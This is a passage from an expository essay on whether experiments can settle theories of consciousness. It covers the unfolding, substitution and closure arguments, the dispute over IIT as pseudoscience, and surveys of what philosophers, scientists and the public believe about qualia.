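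Brain data may still provide some evidence for choosing among the remaining views. Chen and Yoshimi (2023), in *The metaphysical neutrality of cognitive science*, contrast two possible patterns. A complete brain state might always go with the same experience, which fits best with physicalism and idealism. Or it might only make certain experiences more probable, which fits best with dualism. Neither pattern would settle the question. A dualist who believes in strict psychophysical laws also expects the first pattern. And if two apparently identical brain states went with different experiences, physicalists could attribute this to a difference that the instruments had missed.

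### Whether simplicity can decide

When two theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simpler one, as Smart did when he identified sensations with brain processes. Kriegel asks why simplicity should make a theory more likely to be true. We have no independent way to measure how complicated the world is, so we can't check whether simple theories match it better.

Biologists have a good reason to prefer simpler hypotheses in some cases. If humans and monkeys share an ancestor, the tailbone they both have needed to originate only once rather than twice. Two independent events are less likely to both happen than either is to happen alone. If their chances are 70% and 50%, the chance of both is 35%. But the two hypotheses about tailbones involve the same kinds of thing and differ only in how often something happened. Physicalists and dualists disagree about how many kinds of thing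 there are, and Kriegel finds it much less clear why a world with fewer kinds should be more probable.

Dualists and physicalists usually agree that there are brain states and experiences. Dualists add that a law connects them, while physicalists add that they are identical. Dualism is therefore not physicalism plus an extra claim, and counting claims doesn't show which addition is more probable.

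Simplicity is more persuasive when it removes a coincidence. Functionalism explains why pain goes with avoidance, while epiphenomenalists have to treat the match as luck. But this advantage depends on the claim that playing a certain role is enough to make a state hurt, and the explanatory gap puts that claim in doubt. Simplicity can also help decide between physicalism and dualism if the other arguments for each are equally strong, but people who find the zombie or Mary arguments convincing don't think they are.

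### The unfolding argument

Three formal arguments suggest that it is harder than it looks to show by experiment even which physical feature of the brain accompanies experience, let alone how the two are connected.

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, criticise theories that tie consciousness to the way the parts of a system affect one another. Two such theories, IIT and recurrent processing theory, hold that a conscious system must contain feedback loops, so a feedforward system, in which signals travel in only one direction, is never conscious.

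A system's answers might not reveal whether it has loops. Suppose, for example, that a system receives three inputs, each 0 or 1, and has to report whether the number of 1s is odd. One design uses a single unit that starts at 0 and feeds its state back into itself. The unit switches state when a 1 arrives and stays the same when a 0 arrives, so its final state is 1 if the number of 1s was odd.

A loop-free design uses two units. Unit A outputs 1 if the first two inputs differ and 0 if they match. Unit B outputs 1 if A's output differs from the third input and 0 if they match.

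| Inputs | Looped unit after each input | Unit A | Unit B (the answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, **0** | 0 | **0** |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, **1** | 0 | **1** |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, **1** | 1 | **1** |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, **0** | 1 | **0** |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, **1** | 1 | **1** |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, **0** | 1 | **0** |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, **0** | 0 | **0** |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, **1** | 0 | **1** |

The two designs always give the same answer. The loop-free design "unfolds" the loop by using a separate unit for each step instead of reusing one. It needs another unit for every extra input, while the looped unit can handle a sequence of any length, so unfolding a brain would take an enormous number of units. But mathematicians have proved that feedforward networks, like networks with loops, can approximate any input-output function as closely as desired.

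Slightly reworded, the argument runs:

1. Scientists study consciousness using physical measurements that depend on people's reports.
2. For any system with loops, there could be a loop-free system that responds to every input in the same way.
3. No experiment can distinguish the two systems without looking inside them.
4. Looking inside can't show which one is conscious, because the link between inner workings and consciousness is what scientists are trying to discover.
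5. Therefore theories that require loops are either false or beyond scientific testing.

If the loop-free system can be conscious, the theories are false. If their supporters insist that it can't be, nothing in its behaviour could prove the theories wrong.

Doerig and colleagues imagine surgeons replacing the sound-processing areas of someone's brain with a loop-free implant that sends the same signals to the rest of the brain. The patient still says the rain sounds like music. A supporter of IIT has to say that the patient's experience of sound has changed or vanished, although nothing the patient says or does shows it. This patient resembles Joe, whose neurons surgeons replaced with chips, so anyone convinced by Chalmers's replacement argument has a reason to doubt that loops are necessary.

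IIT also allows an experience to differ completely from the report. Doerig and colleagues describe a feedforward network that reports seeing a cat. An engineer adds a looped part with whatever structure IIT assigns to the smell of ham, then a feedforward part that cancels the looped part's effect on the output. According to IIT, the network now smells ham, but it still reports seeing a cat.

Doerig and colleagues think the argument does not apply to functionalist theories. GNWT, for example, requires only that a system broadcast information. A feedforward network can do this by copying information from each layer to the next while other networks read it.

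Critics of the unfolding argument reply that it would also count against functionalism. Functionalists care about how a system gets from its inputs to its outputs, and very different procedures can give the same outputs. For example, a look-up table could store a suitable response to everything anyone might say in a conversation of limited length. It would talk like a person with a global workspace but would only be finding entries in a list. If a theory is unscientific because it relies on differences that don't show in behaviour, most functionalist theories are unscientific too. Defenders answer that the table does have a workspace, if "workspace" is a functional term. But then having a workspace means little more than behaving in the right way, so the theory becomes a form of behaviourism.

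Critics also object that people know about their own experience directly, so researchers could use magnetic pulses to disrupt feedback in their own visual cortex and notice whether anything looked different, without assuming any theory. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) respond in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that nobody can measure experience except through reports, brain activity and the relation between them. They add that IIT undermines itself, because its supporters rely on people's reports when they list the properties that every experience has, but people can't trust those reports if experience can change without affecting anything measurable.

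The experiment with magnetic pulses also has a more practical limitation, because the pulses would disrupt both the feedback loops and the work they do, so either disruption could explain a change in experience. To separate the two, researchers would need a loop-free device that did the same work, such as the hearing implant. But a patient with the implant would report no change whether or not their experience had changed.

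Experiments could still provide some evidence, though not proof, for the theories that loops matter in human brains. They would do so if experience always came and went with feedback, and complex feedforward activity never seemed to contribute to it. Doerig and colleagues have a rival explanation. They suggest that brains use loops because feedforward networks doing the same work would often need too many neurons to fit inside a skull. Phi, IIT's measure of integrated information, might then track consciousness in people without being identical to it. The argument therefore shows that reports alone can't settle whether experience depends on loops or on the work they do, but not that a theory about loops is unscientific.

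### The substitution argument

In *Falsification and consciousness*, Kleiner and Hoel (2021) treat unfolding as a special case of a problem that affects almost every current theory. They divide an experiment's data into two parts. A theorist uses internal data, such as a brain scan, to predict what someone is experiencing, and the experimenter infers the experience from report data, such as words or button presses. The theory fails if the inferred experience isn't among those the theory predicts.

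Suppose a theory predicts that people see a cat when brain area 1 is active and a dog when area 2 is active. A volunteer says "cat", and the scan shows activity in area 1, as predicted. But another system could say "cat" when area 2 is active. Kleiner and Hoel call swapping the volunteer for this system a substitution. The report is the same, so the experimenter again infers that the system sees a cat. But the theory now predicts a dog, so either the theory is wrong or the report is misleading.

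To generalise from this example, Kleiner and Hoel need two assumptions:

- *The theory is minimally informative.* For any prediction it makes, there are other internal data from which it makes an incompatible prediction.
- *Internal data and report data are independent.* The internal data could have been different even if the report had stayed the same.

The proof starts with any report and any internal data that could accompany it. Because the theory is minimally informative, it makes an incompatible prediction from some other internal data. Because reports and internal data are independent, some possible system combines those other data with the same report. The experimenter infers the same experience in both cases, but that experience can't match both predictions. This holds for every possible report, so if the experimenter can trust even one kind of report, the theory is false, whether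 or not anyone builds the system that refutes it.

Systems that respond the same way but work differently inside seem easy to find. Engineers can change the hidden layers of an artificial neural network while keeping its outputs the same, and a general-purpose computer can imitate the responses of machines built on completely different principles.

A theorist could avoid this result by making the internal data depend on the reports, for example by holding that people experience exactly the information they can report. But Kleiner and Hoel prove that if the report data completely fix the internal data, the theory is either already false or impossible to refute. Its predictions can't vary independently of the reports, so a researcher who knows what the instruments could record doesn't need to run the experiment.

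GNWT could face either problem, depending on what "workspace" means. If the workspace is a network involving the prefrontal cortex, a system without that network could make the same reports. If the workspace is whatever makes information available for report, no report can count against the theory. In practice, GNWT's supporters have based their predictions on the first definition, and some of those predictions failed in the Cogitate study.

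Some critics of the unfolding argument respond that theories should be tested only on humans, because humans are the only creatures that people are certain are conscious. Kleiner and Hoel object that this would rule out the behaviour of all other animals as evidence of consciousness. They also suspect that magnetic stimulation could change the internal data in a human brain without changing the person's report.

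But researchers don't have to trust every report equally or trust only those of humans. A monkey's response can be evidence because its brain is similar to a person's, while the word "cat" from a look-up table is almost no evidence. If experimenters take into account what produced a report, a substitution that uses a very different system no longer refutes the theory. The difficulty is that the rival theories disagree about which similarities matter. Supporters of IIT care about connections, and functionalists care about the processing that the connections make possible.

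Kleiner and Hoel explain why the problem doesn't arise for temperature. Physicists can measure the motion of molecules and separately use a thermometer, which responds to the temperature. Researchers who study consciousness, by contrast, usually assume that a person's physical state fixes both the scan and the report, and that the experience adds nothing. An identity theorist can reply that if pain *is* a brain state, it affects what people say just as temperature affects a thermometer. Kleiner and Hoel see two possible solutions. Researchers could give up causal closure, or they could look for theories in which reports and internal data depend on each other only partly, though Kleiner and Hoel know of none.

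### The closure theorem

Kleiner and Hartmann (2021), in *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice*, argue that closure itself prevents experiments from deciding between theories. They use the following definitions, given here in simplified form:

- A theory of consciousness *obeys closure* if it makes no changes to the physical events that natural science determines. "Natural science" includes its future discoveries.
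- Two theories are *empirically indistinguishable* if they allow exactly the same results in every experiment to which both apply.
- An assumption is *unscientific* if it makes all the theories that obey it empirically indistinguishable.

Scientists can't use a measurement unless someone stores or transmits the result. A hard disk stores data in tiny magnetic regions, each pointing in one of two directions, so two copies of a disk can't hold different data unless at least one region differs. The same is true of ink on paper, the sound waves of a spoken word, and the signal in a cable attached to a button. People who introspect also have to speak or write to tell other scientists what they found. Kleiner and Hartmann conclude that physical events completely determine the data, whatever caused those events.

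The proof starts with all the physical events that natural science determines, some of which produce the data in an experiment. A theory that obeys closure accepts all these events, including those in the storage device, so it allows the data they produce. Any two theories that obey closure therefore allow the same results in every experiment, and no experiment could distinguish them. Kleiner and Hartmann apply this argument to functionalism, the identity theory, illusionism, GNWT and IIT. It does not apply to theories in which consciousness changes physical events, such as collapse models.

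The theorem applies only to theories that are right about every physical event they mention, so a theory can fail many tests before the theorem applies to it. In the Cogitate study, GNWT's supporters predicted a second prefrontal burst that the electrodes did not detect. Kleiner and Hartmann accept that experiments can show a theory to be wrong about physical events. But on their definition, a theory that predicts a burst that never happens doesn't obey closure, because natural science doesn't determine any such burst, so the result isn't a counterexample to the theorem. That is a strange way to describe the mistake, because GNWT's supporters were wrong about some neurons but never denied that physical events have sufficient physical causes.

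Understood this way, the theorem may prove too much. Two biologists could agree about every physical event in a virus but disagree about whether it is alive. The same records would fit both their theories, but nobody would blame causal closure for that. Kleiner and Hartmann say that the theorem doesn't apply to theories of temperature because changing such a theory changes what it implies about molecules. But then those theories imply different physical events, as GNWT and IIT do in practice.

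A dualist can reply that asking whether a patient is in pain, unlike asking about the virus, isn't just asking how to use a word. If that is right, the theorem does describe a real limit. Two theories could agree about every neuron and spoken word but disagree about who is in pain, and no record would show which was correct.

Researchers can still make progress by assuming that people's reports are usually true. Suppose people report seeing faces whenever the back of the cortex contains information about them, whether or not the front does. Someone who thinks experience depends only on the front would have to say that people often report seeing faces they don't experience. No stored data would contradict this, but most researchers would reject the theory because it implies that ordinary reports are so unreliable. Kleiner and Hartmann's proof leaves out auxiliary assumptions of this kind,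 which scientists in every field use to test theories. But assuming that reports are usually true doesn't help decide between physicalism and epiphenomenalism, because supporters of both think the reports are true.

Even if closure made some theories impossible to distinguish, that would not show that closure is false, because the evidence for it comes from physiology and would be just as strong.

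### Whether integrated information theory is pseudoscience

In 2023 a group of researchers published an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues defended the charge in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (*Nature Neuroscience*, 2025). The paper has about a hundred contributors, including Dennett, Frankish and three of the four researchers who proposed the unfolding argument.

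Klincewicz and colleagues mainly object that IIT's core claims are untestable even in principle. Calculating phi exactly requires considering how every part of a system limits its past and future states, at every scale from quantum events to brain regions and from nanoseconds to days. So far researchers can do this only for idealised systems with a few units. Klincewicz and colleagues also point out that IIT's starting claims about experience, which its supporters describe as irrefutable, have changed over the years and don't determine a single formula for phi. The theory also implies that a simple grid of logic gates can be conscious when every gate is inactive. They compare attributing consciousness to such a grid with attributing a soul to it, because neither would have observable consequences.

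They accept that some research inspired by IIT is scientific. In several studies, researchers stimulated the brain with magnetic pulses and found that its response was less complex in dreamless sleep and under anaesthesia than when people were awake. But the researchers measured complexity in general, not phi, and other theories also predict that complexity will fall when people lose consciousness.

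The difficulty of calculating phi is a practical problem. Chemists can't solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for a large protein, but they test the theory on small molecules and use approximations for larger ones. IIT's supporters need an approximation that tracks phi more closely than it tracks other kinds of complexity, and Klincewicz and colleagues are right that the existing studies don't provide one. The inactive grid is a more serious problem, since even an exact value of phi wouldn't help anyone find out whether the grid feels anything.

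In *Is IIT empirically testable*, Mørch answers the charge by dividing IIT into an empirical part and a metaphysical part. The empirical part is the claim that consciousness occurs wherever phi is at a maximum. The metaphysical part concerns why consciousness and maximal phi occur together, and whether anyone can derive the connection from the nature of experience. Mørch thinks researchers can test the empirical part against other theories, at least in principle. Physicalists, dualists and panpsychists could all accept the empirical part and explain it in their own ways.

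Mørch is replying partly to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who, according to Mørch, argues that most theories of consciousness are compatible with physicalism, while IIT seems closer to idealism. On this view, scientists could therefore test conjectures within each picture of the world, but not the pictures themselves. Mørch largely agrees, but adds that the physicalism behind other theories is also metaphysical. If untestable assumptions of this kind made a theory unscientific, GNWT would be unscientific too whenever its supporters claimed that broadcasting *is* consciousness and doesn't merely accompany it.

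IIT's supporters have also claimed that neurons don't truly exist, which Klincewicz and colleagues cite as an example of overreach. Mørch suggests this means that a conscious system has causal powers its parts lack, so only the system exists in the full sense. Mørch still calls this view mysterious, but it doesn't make the physical world an illusion.

Klincewicz and colleagues define pseudoscience as unscientific claims falsely presented as scientific. Some public claims by IIT's supporters may deserve that label, such as that the whole cosmos is "suffused with sentience". The label fits the theory as a whole less well, because its supporters agreed in advance to predictions that could fail, and one of the most important did. Critics can reply that those predictions didn't follow from the core of IIT, but the same is true of GNWT's predictions about the prefrontal cortex.

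### What better instruments could change

Michel (2019), in *Consciousness Science Underdetermined*, shows that nineteenth-century researchers already disagreed about which physical processes consciousness depends on, and about whether people are conscious of more than they can report. Like researchers today, they tried to set metaphysics aside and look for the physical "conditions of consciousness". Michel suggests that both disputes have lasted because researchers can always keep their theories, whatever the evidence.

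The disagreement about physical processes may be partly a matter of poor tools, since better recordings have already ruled out some specific predictions.

It is harder to see how new instruments could show whether people experience more than they can report. According to Mørch, supporters of GNWT assume that nobody can have an experience without access to it, while supporters of IIT think people can. If a scan showed that someone had no access to a picture, only supporters of GNWT would conclude that the person hadn't experienced it. The two sides would have to agree on some other sign of experience before they could use the scan to settle the question, and perhaps they could find one by studying cases where they already agree.

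Love (2026), in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*, argues that scientists will never answer questions about what experience is like, because any observer must in principle be able to check a scientific finding, and only the subject of an experience has access to it. Love proposes replacing "consciousness" with "the meaning of life" in the title of a scientific paper to see whether the project still makes sense. On this view, people who say that an AI system is conscious and people who say that it isn't both make the mistake of treating the question as one that outside evidence could settle.

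The comparison with the meaning of life is not convincing. An anaesthetist can make experience stop by increasing the dose of a drug, and the patient can later describe what it was like just before it stopped. Love accepts that such research is scientific but thinks it concerns only what accompanies experience. But scientists often infer things they can't observe, so inferences about a pain aren't unscientific just because other people can't observe it. Love's argument is more persuasive about a power grid, which on some versions of IIT could have more phi than a human brain. A grid can't describe its experiences, and it is too different from the creatures that can for us to generalise from them, so engineers could measure every current in it and still be unable to check whether it feels anything.

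## Surveys of philosophers, scientists and the public

Several answers to how qualia relate to matter fit the experimental results, so people who know the same evidence can still disagree. Surveys measure how their opinions divide and whether people who have never studied the question also find experience puzzling.

### What philosophers believe

For *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 (about 23%) responded. Most of those invited held regular posts in philosophy departments in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK or the US. The rest worked in other countries but had published in English. Everyone received the questions about mind and zombies. Only a random sixth had to answer each of the questions about consciousness and the hard problem. Others could choose to, and about 1,000 people answered each one.

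| Question | Accept or lean towards each answer |
|---|---|
| Mind | Physicalism 51.9%, non-physicalism 32.1%, other 15.9% |
| Consciousness | Functionalism 33.0%, dualism 22.0%, identity theory 13.3%, panpsychism 7.5%, eliminativism 4.5%, other 22.7% |
| Zombies | Conceivable but not possible 36.5%, metaphysically possible 24.4%, inconceivable 16.4%, other 22.5% |
| Is there a hard problem? | Yes 62.4%, no 29.8%, other 7.9% |

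Some percentages add up to more than 100 because people could choose several answers. "Other" includes people who were undecided or found the question unclear.

More philosophers accept that there is a hard problem of consciousness than reject physicalism. Only 48% did not choose physicalism, so some physicalists also accept the hard problem, unless the thousand philosophers who answered the question about it were unrepresentative. The most popular answer about zombies also fits type-B physicalism, which accepts an epistemic gap between the physical and consciousness but no ontological one.

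The answer labels are less precise than the percentages suggest. Eliminativists deny that consciousness exists, so an illusionist like Frankish, who denies only a theory of it, might not choose eliminativism. 77 people chose panpsychism, but only 22 said that any particles are conscious. Some of the others may have skipped the question about particles or had in mind a view such as cosmopsychism, which doesn't require conscious particles.

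The respondents were not a random sample. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were over-represented by about half. When Bourget and Chalmers corrected for specialism and gender, support for physicalism fell from 50.4% to 48.5%. These figures are lower than the one in the table because they include people who skipped the question. So it is unclear whether physicalists are a majority, but they clearly outnumber non-physicalists. Four in five respondents also identified with the analytic tradition, so the survey is weak evidence about the views of philosophers outside it.

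### Specialists, and changes since 2009

Philosophers of mind are slightly more physicalist than their colleagues. Excluding "other" answers, 67% of philosophers of mind chose physicalism, compared with 61% of other philosophers, and 27% called zombies inconceivable, compared with 20%. Bourget and Chalmers list no significant difference between the two groups on the hard problem.

Specialists know the arguments better, which is a reason to give their opinions more weight, but people's opinions can also influence what they specialise in. In the philosophy of religion, 78% of specialists believe in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers, and many of the specialists may have chosen the subject because they already believed. Philosophers who believe in God are also less likely to accept physicalism about the mind (the correlation is −0.52, where 0 would mean no relation and −1 a perfect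 negative one). Philosophers' answers about the mind may therefore reflect their general outlook as well as their judgements about the zombie and Mary thought experiments.

Bourget and Chalmers ran a similar survey in 2009, in which 56.5% of philosophers chose physicalism. The figure was nearly five points lower in the 2020 survey, the latest in the series, but that survey covered many more departments. Among comparable departments, support for physicalism rose slightly, from 56.5% to 57.4%, and the share who thought zombies possible fell from 23.3% to 19.9%. Among people who answered both surveys, support for physicalism fell from 61.1% to 59.3%, and the share who thought zombies possible rose from 20.2% to 21.7%. Opinion therefore did not clearly shift either way over the eleven years.

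The blog post *Materialism remains the majority view but only just* (Conscience and Consciousness, 2021) cites panpsychism's inclusion as an option in the 2020 survey, but not the 2009 one, as a sign of its rising status. Panpsychism may well have become more respectable, but the change in options is weak evidence of that. The 2009 survey had no question about theories of consciousness, so functionalism and the identity theory weren't options either.

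Bourget and Chalmers do not present their results as evidence about which views are true. Philosophers' opinions could be a guide to the truth if philosophy tends to converge on it, but the two say it isn't clear that it does. The figures are better evidence that the question is still open, since a third of the people who teach philosophy reject physicalism and physicalists have not persuaded them in a decade of argument.

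### Scientists who study consciousness

In *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state* (2022), Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues analysed answers from 166 consciousness researchers who had attended the 2018 or 2019 meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness. About 39% were graduate students and 28% were faculty. Most worked in neuroscience, psychology or philosophy.

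About two-thirds (67.5%) thought that an explanation of all functions and behaviour would still leave out something about consciousness. Almost the same share (67.3%) thought that a complete biophysical explanation of consciousness was possible. If nearly everyone answered both questions, at least a third must have held both views. The views are consistent, since an identity theorist, for example, might think that the biology of the brain can explain consciousness but that functions alone cannot.

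Francken and colleagues warn that the question about functions was ambiguous. Some respondents may have thought it asked whether consciousness *has* a function. The result is therefore not directly comparable with the finding that 62% of philosophers accept a hard problem.

The zombie question also differed from the one philosophers answered. It was whether zombies are possible given the actual laws of physics, and 34% said yes. A dualist could answer either way, depending on whether they count the laws that link brains with experience as laws of physics.

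Nearly 90% of respondents said that Mary would learn something new about colour vision when she left her room. This was the only general question on which more than three-quarters agreed. Most physicalists who discuss Mary also think she gains something, so this result doesn't show that the respondents reject physicalism.

Two other results bear on particular kinds of dualism. Almost 72% thought that consciousness evolved because it serves an adaptive function, which epiphenomenalists have to deny. Only 14% found quantum theories of consciousness promising, and 54% said they were not promising. This suggests that most researchers would doubt a theory in which consciousness collapses wave functions, though few of them are physicists.

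*Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience* describes a much larger survey of 2,657 neuroscientists. Two-thirds endorsed reductive physicalism, while earlier studies found materialist views among 53% of Brazilian psychiatrists and 40% of European healthcare workers. Only a third of the neuroscientists explicitly rejected the idea that neuroscience could solve the hard problem. The paper contrasts this with the two-thirds of consciousness researchers who expect an explanatory gap to remain, and concludes that neuroscientists are more optimistic. They may be, but part of the contrast could come from the wording of the questions, because someone can believe that explaining functions leaves something out and still expect neuroscientists to explain what is left.

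### Consciousness, digestion and water

Metzgar, Lombrozo and Graziano (2025), in *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness*, asked members of the public to rate their agreement with the same statements about consciousness and digestion. The statements covered whether each process consists of something physical, whether physical things are necessary for it, whether they are sufficient for it, and whether it interacts with the physical world. Separating these questions is useful because a dualist can accept that experiences require a brain while denying that they are physical.

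People generally treated digestion as physical, but their answers about consciousness were mixed. The comparison makes it unlikely that they just disliked or misunderstood statements of this kind, but it doesn't show why they treated consciousness differently. They may have been thinking of how experiences feel, or may only have known that scientists understand digestion better.

People with a stronger belief in an immortal soul gave more non-physicalist answers about consciousness. This correlation can't show whether their religion shaped their view of the mind or a sense that the mind is not physical made a soul easier to believe in.

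In *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, Díaz compared people's judgments about pain and water. In the first of four online studies, 58 people read that every pain involves activity in a particular part of the brain and that every sample of water has the composition H2O. Of these, 79% agreed that the feeling of pain "is just" the neural activity, and 81% agreed that this activity fully explains the properties of pain. Average agreement was not significantly lower for pain than for water. A second study, with 64 people, produced similar figures for pain, and the amount participants read before answering made no significant difference.

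Díaz then tried to bring out the puzzle by telling another 60 people that pain is subjective, that neural activity is objective, and that it remains controversial whether they are the same thing. Agreement fell to 57% for the identity and 47% for the explanation. Some of those who rejected the identity wrote that pain is more than neural activity, while others wrote that brain science is still too undeveloped. The raters often disagreed about how to classify these comments, so Díaz advises caution about the exact numbers.

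The last study asked 119 people about both the identity and the gap. 41% leaned towards a gap and 48% leaned against one. People who thought the research was of good quality, or fairly complete, were less likely to see a gap. Paying attention to one's own feelings made no significant difference. Díaz concludes that people who see a problem are mostly doubting the science, and that this suggests there is no hard problem.

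That conclusion goes too far. Díaz measured attention to experience by asking people how far they agreed with statements such as "I can feel close to someone, even in moments of silence", which has little to do with noticing what a pain is like. People may also have rated the research poorly because they already rejected its conclusion. Díaz checked for this, but with the same measure. A problem can also be real even if few people notice it, as with the question of why the night sky is dark, which astronomers still had to explain.

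The studies show that people's answers depend heavily on what they have just read. Agreement that brain activity fully explains pain was 81% in one study and 47% in another, so neither figure is likely to reflect a settled belief.

Earlier work that Díaz reviews is consistent with this. Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo found in 2018 that the more a phenomenon involved subjective experience, the less people expected science to explain it fully. But Justin Sytsma and Eyuphan Ozdemir pointed out that average agreement that science could do so was still above the midpoint for the great majority of items, which suggests that most people do not think experience is beyond science.

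### Robots, zombies and Mary

People without training in philosophy may not have the concept of qualia. Sytsma and Edouard Machery asked philosophers and lay people whether a robot could see red or feel pain. Most philosophers said it could do neither. Lay people tended to deny that it felt pain but generally agreed that it saw red. Sytsma and Machery concluded that lay people do not treat seeing red and feeling pain as two examples of experience with a felt quality. Critics reply that "seeing red" can mean detecting red, which a camera can do.

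Graziano and Christian asked 202 members of the public to say in their own words what consciousness is. Most (89%) described it as something receptive, such as possessing or knowing something. It is unclear whether they were thinking of how an experience feels or only of having information.

The psychologist Iris Berent thinks two ordinary habits of thought create the hard problem. One is intuitive dualism, the tendency to think of the mind as separate from the body. According to Big Think, it comes from two innate systems, one for understanding physical objects and one for understanding other people's minds. The other is essentialism, the belief that each person has an inner essence located in the body.

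Berent (2023), in *The "Hard Problem of Consciousness" Arises from Human Psychology*, uses the two habits to explain reactions to cases like Mary's. Seeing colour seems to involve the body, through the eyes, and so seems more able to transform a person than knowing how colour vision works, which seems to belong to a separate mind. If this is right, Mary's first sight of red strikes people as important because it seems bodily, which is nearly the opposite of Jackson's conclusion.

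A later paper, *Consciousness isn't "hard"*, argues that intuitions about zombies may show only how consciousness seems to people, not what it is. In M3 India's *Our brains trick us into thinking consciousness can reside outside*, Berent says that people call consciousness non-physical when they consider the zombie story, but physical when they consider the story about Mary. Because consciousness itself can't have changed between the two stories, Berent concludes that the difference comes from human psychology.

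However, the two answers may not conflict. The zombie story describes a body that stays the same while consciousness is missing, which encourages people to think of body and consciousness as separate. People may call Mary's experience physical because they expect it to register in her brain, but most dualists expect that too. The change of answer shows that a person's response to one story is poor evidence of what they believe about consciousness, but not that a bias produced either answer.

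Anyone who wants to explain the puzzle by psychology needs to know how widespread it is. Graziano traces it to a simplified model of attention that, on his theory, every normal brain has. If most people see no problem until someone prompts them, as Díaz's results suggest, Graziano needs to explain why a shared mechanism doesn't produce a shared belief. He could say that the belief appears only when people reflect on their experiences. Chalmers similarly claims only that most people have these intuitions "at least among reflective people in contemporary Western cultures". Díaz found no significant link with reflection, but measured reflection with trick questions, such as what place a runner is in after passing the person in second. People can answer those correctly without having thought about experiences such as pain.

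Religious upbringing might partly explain why some people find the puzzle compelling and others don't, which would fit the link with belief in a soul. It can't be the whole explanation, because some atheists also accept the hard problem. In the PhilPapers survey, 67% of philosophers were atheists and 62% accepted the hard problem, so if similar groups of people answered the two questions, at least 29% were atheists who accepted it.
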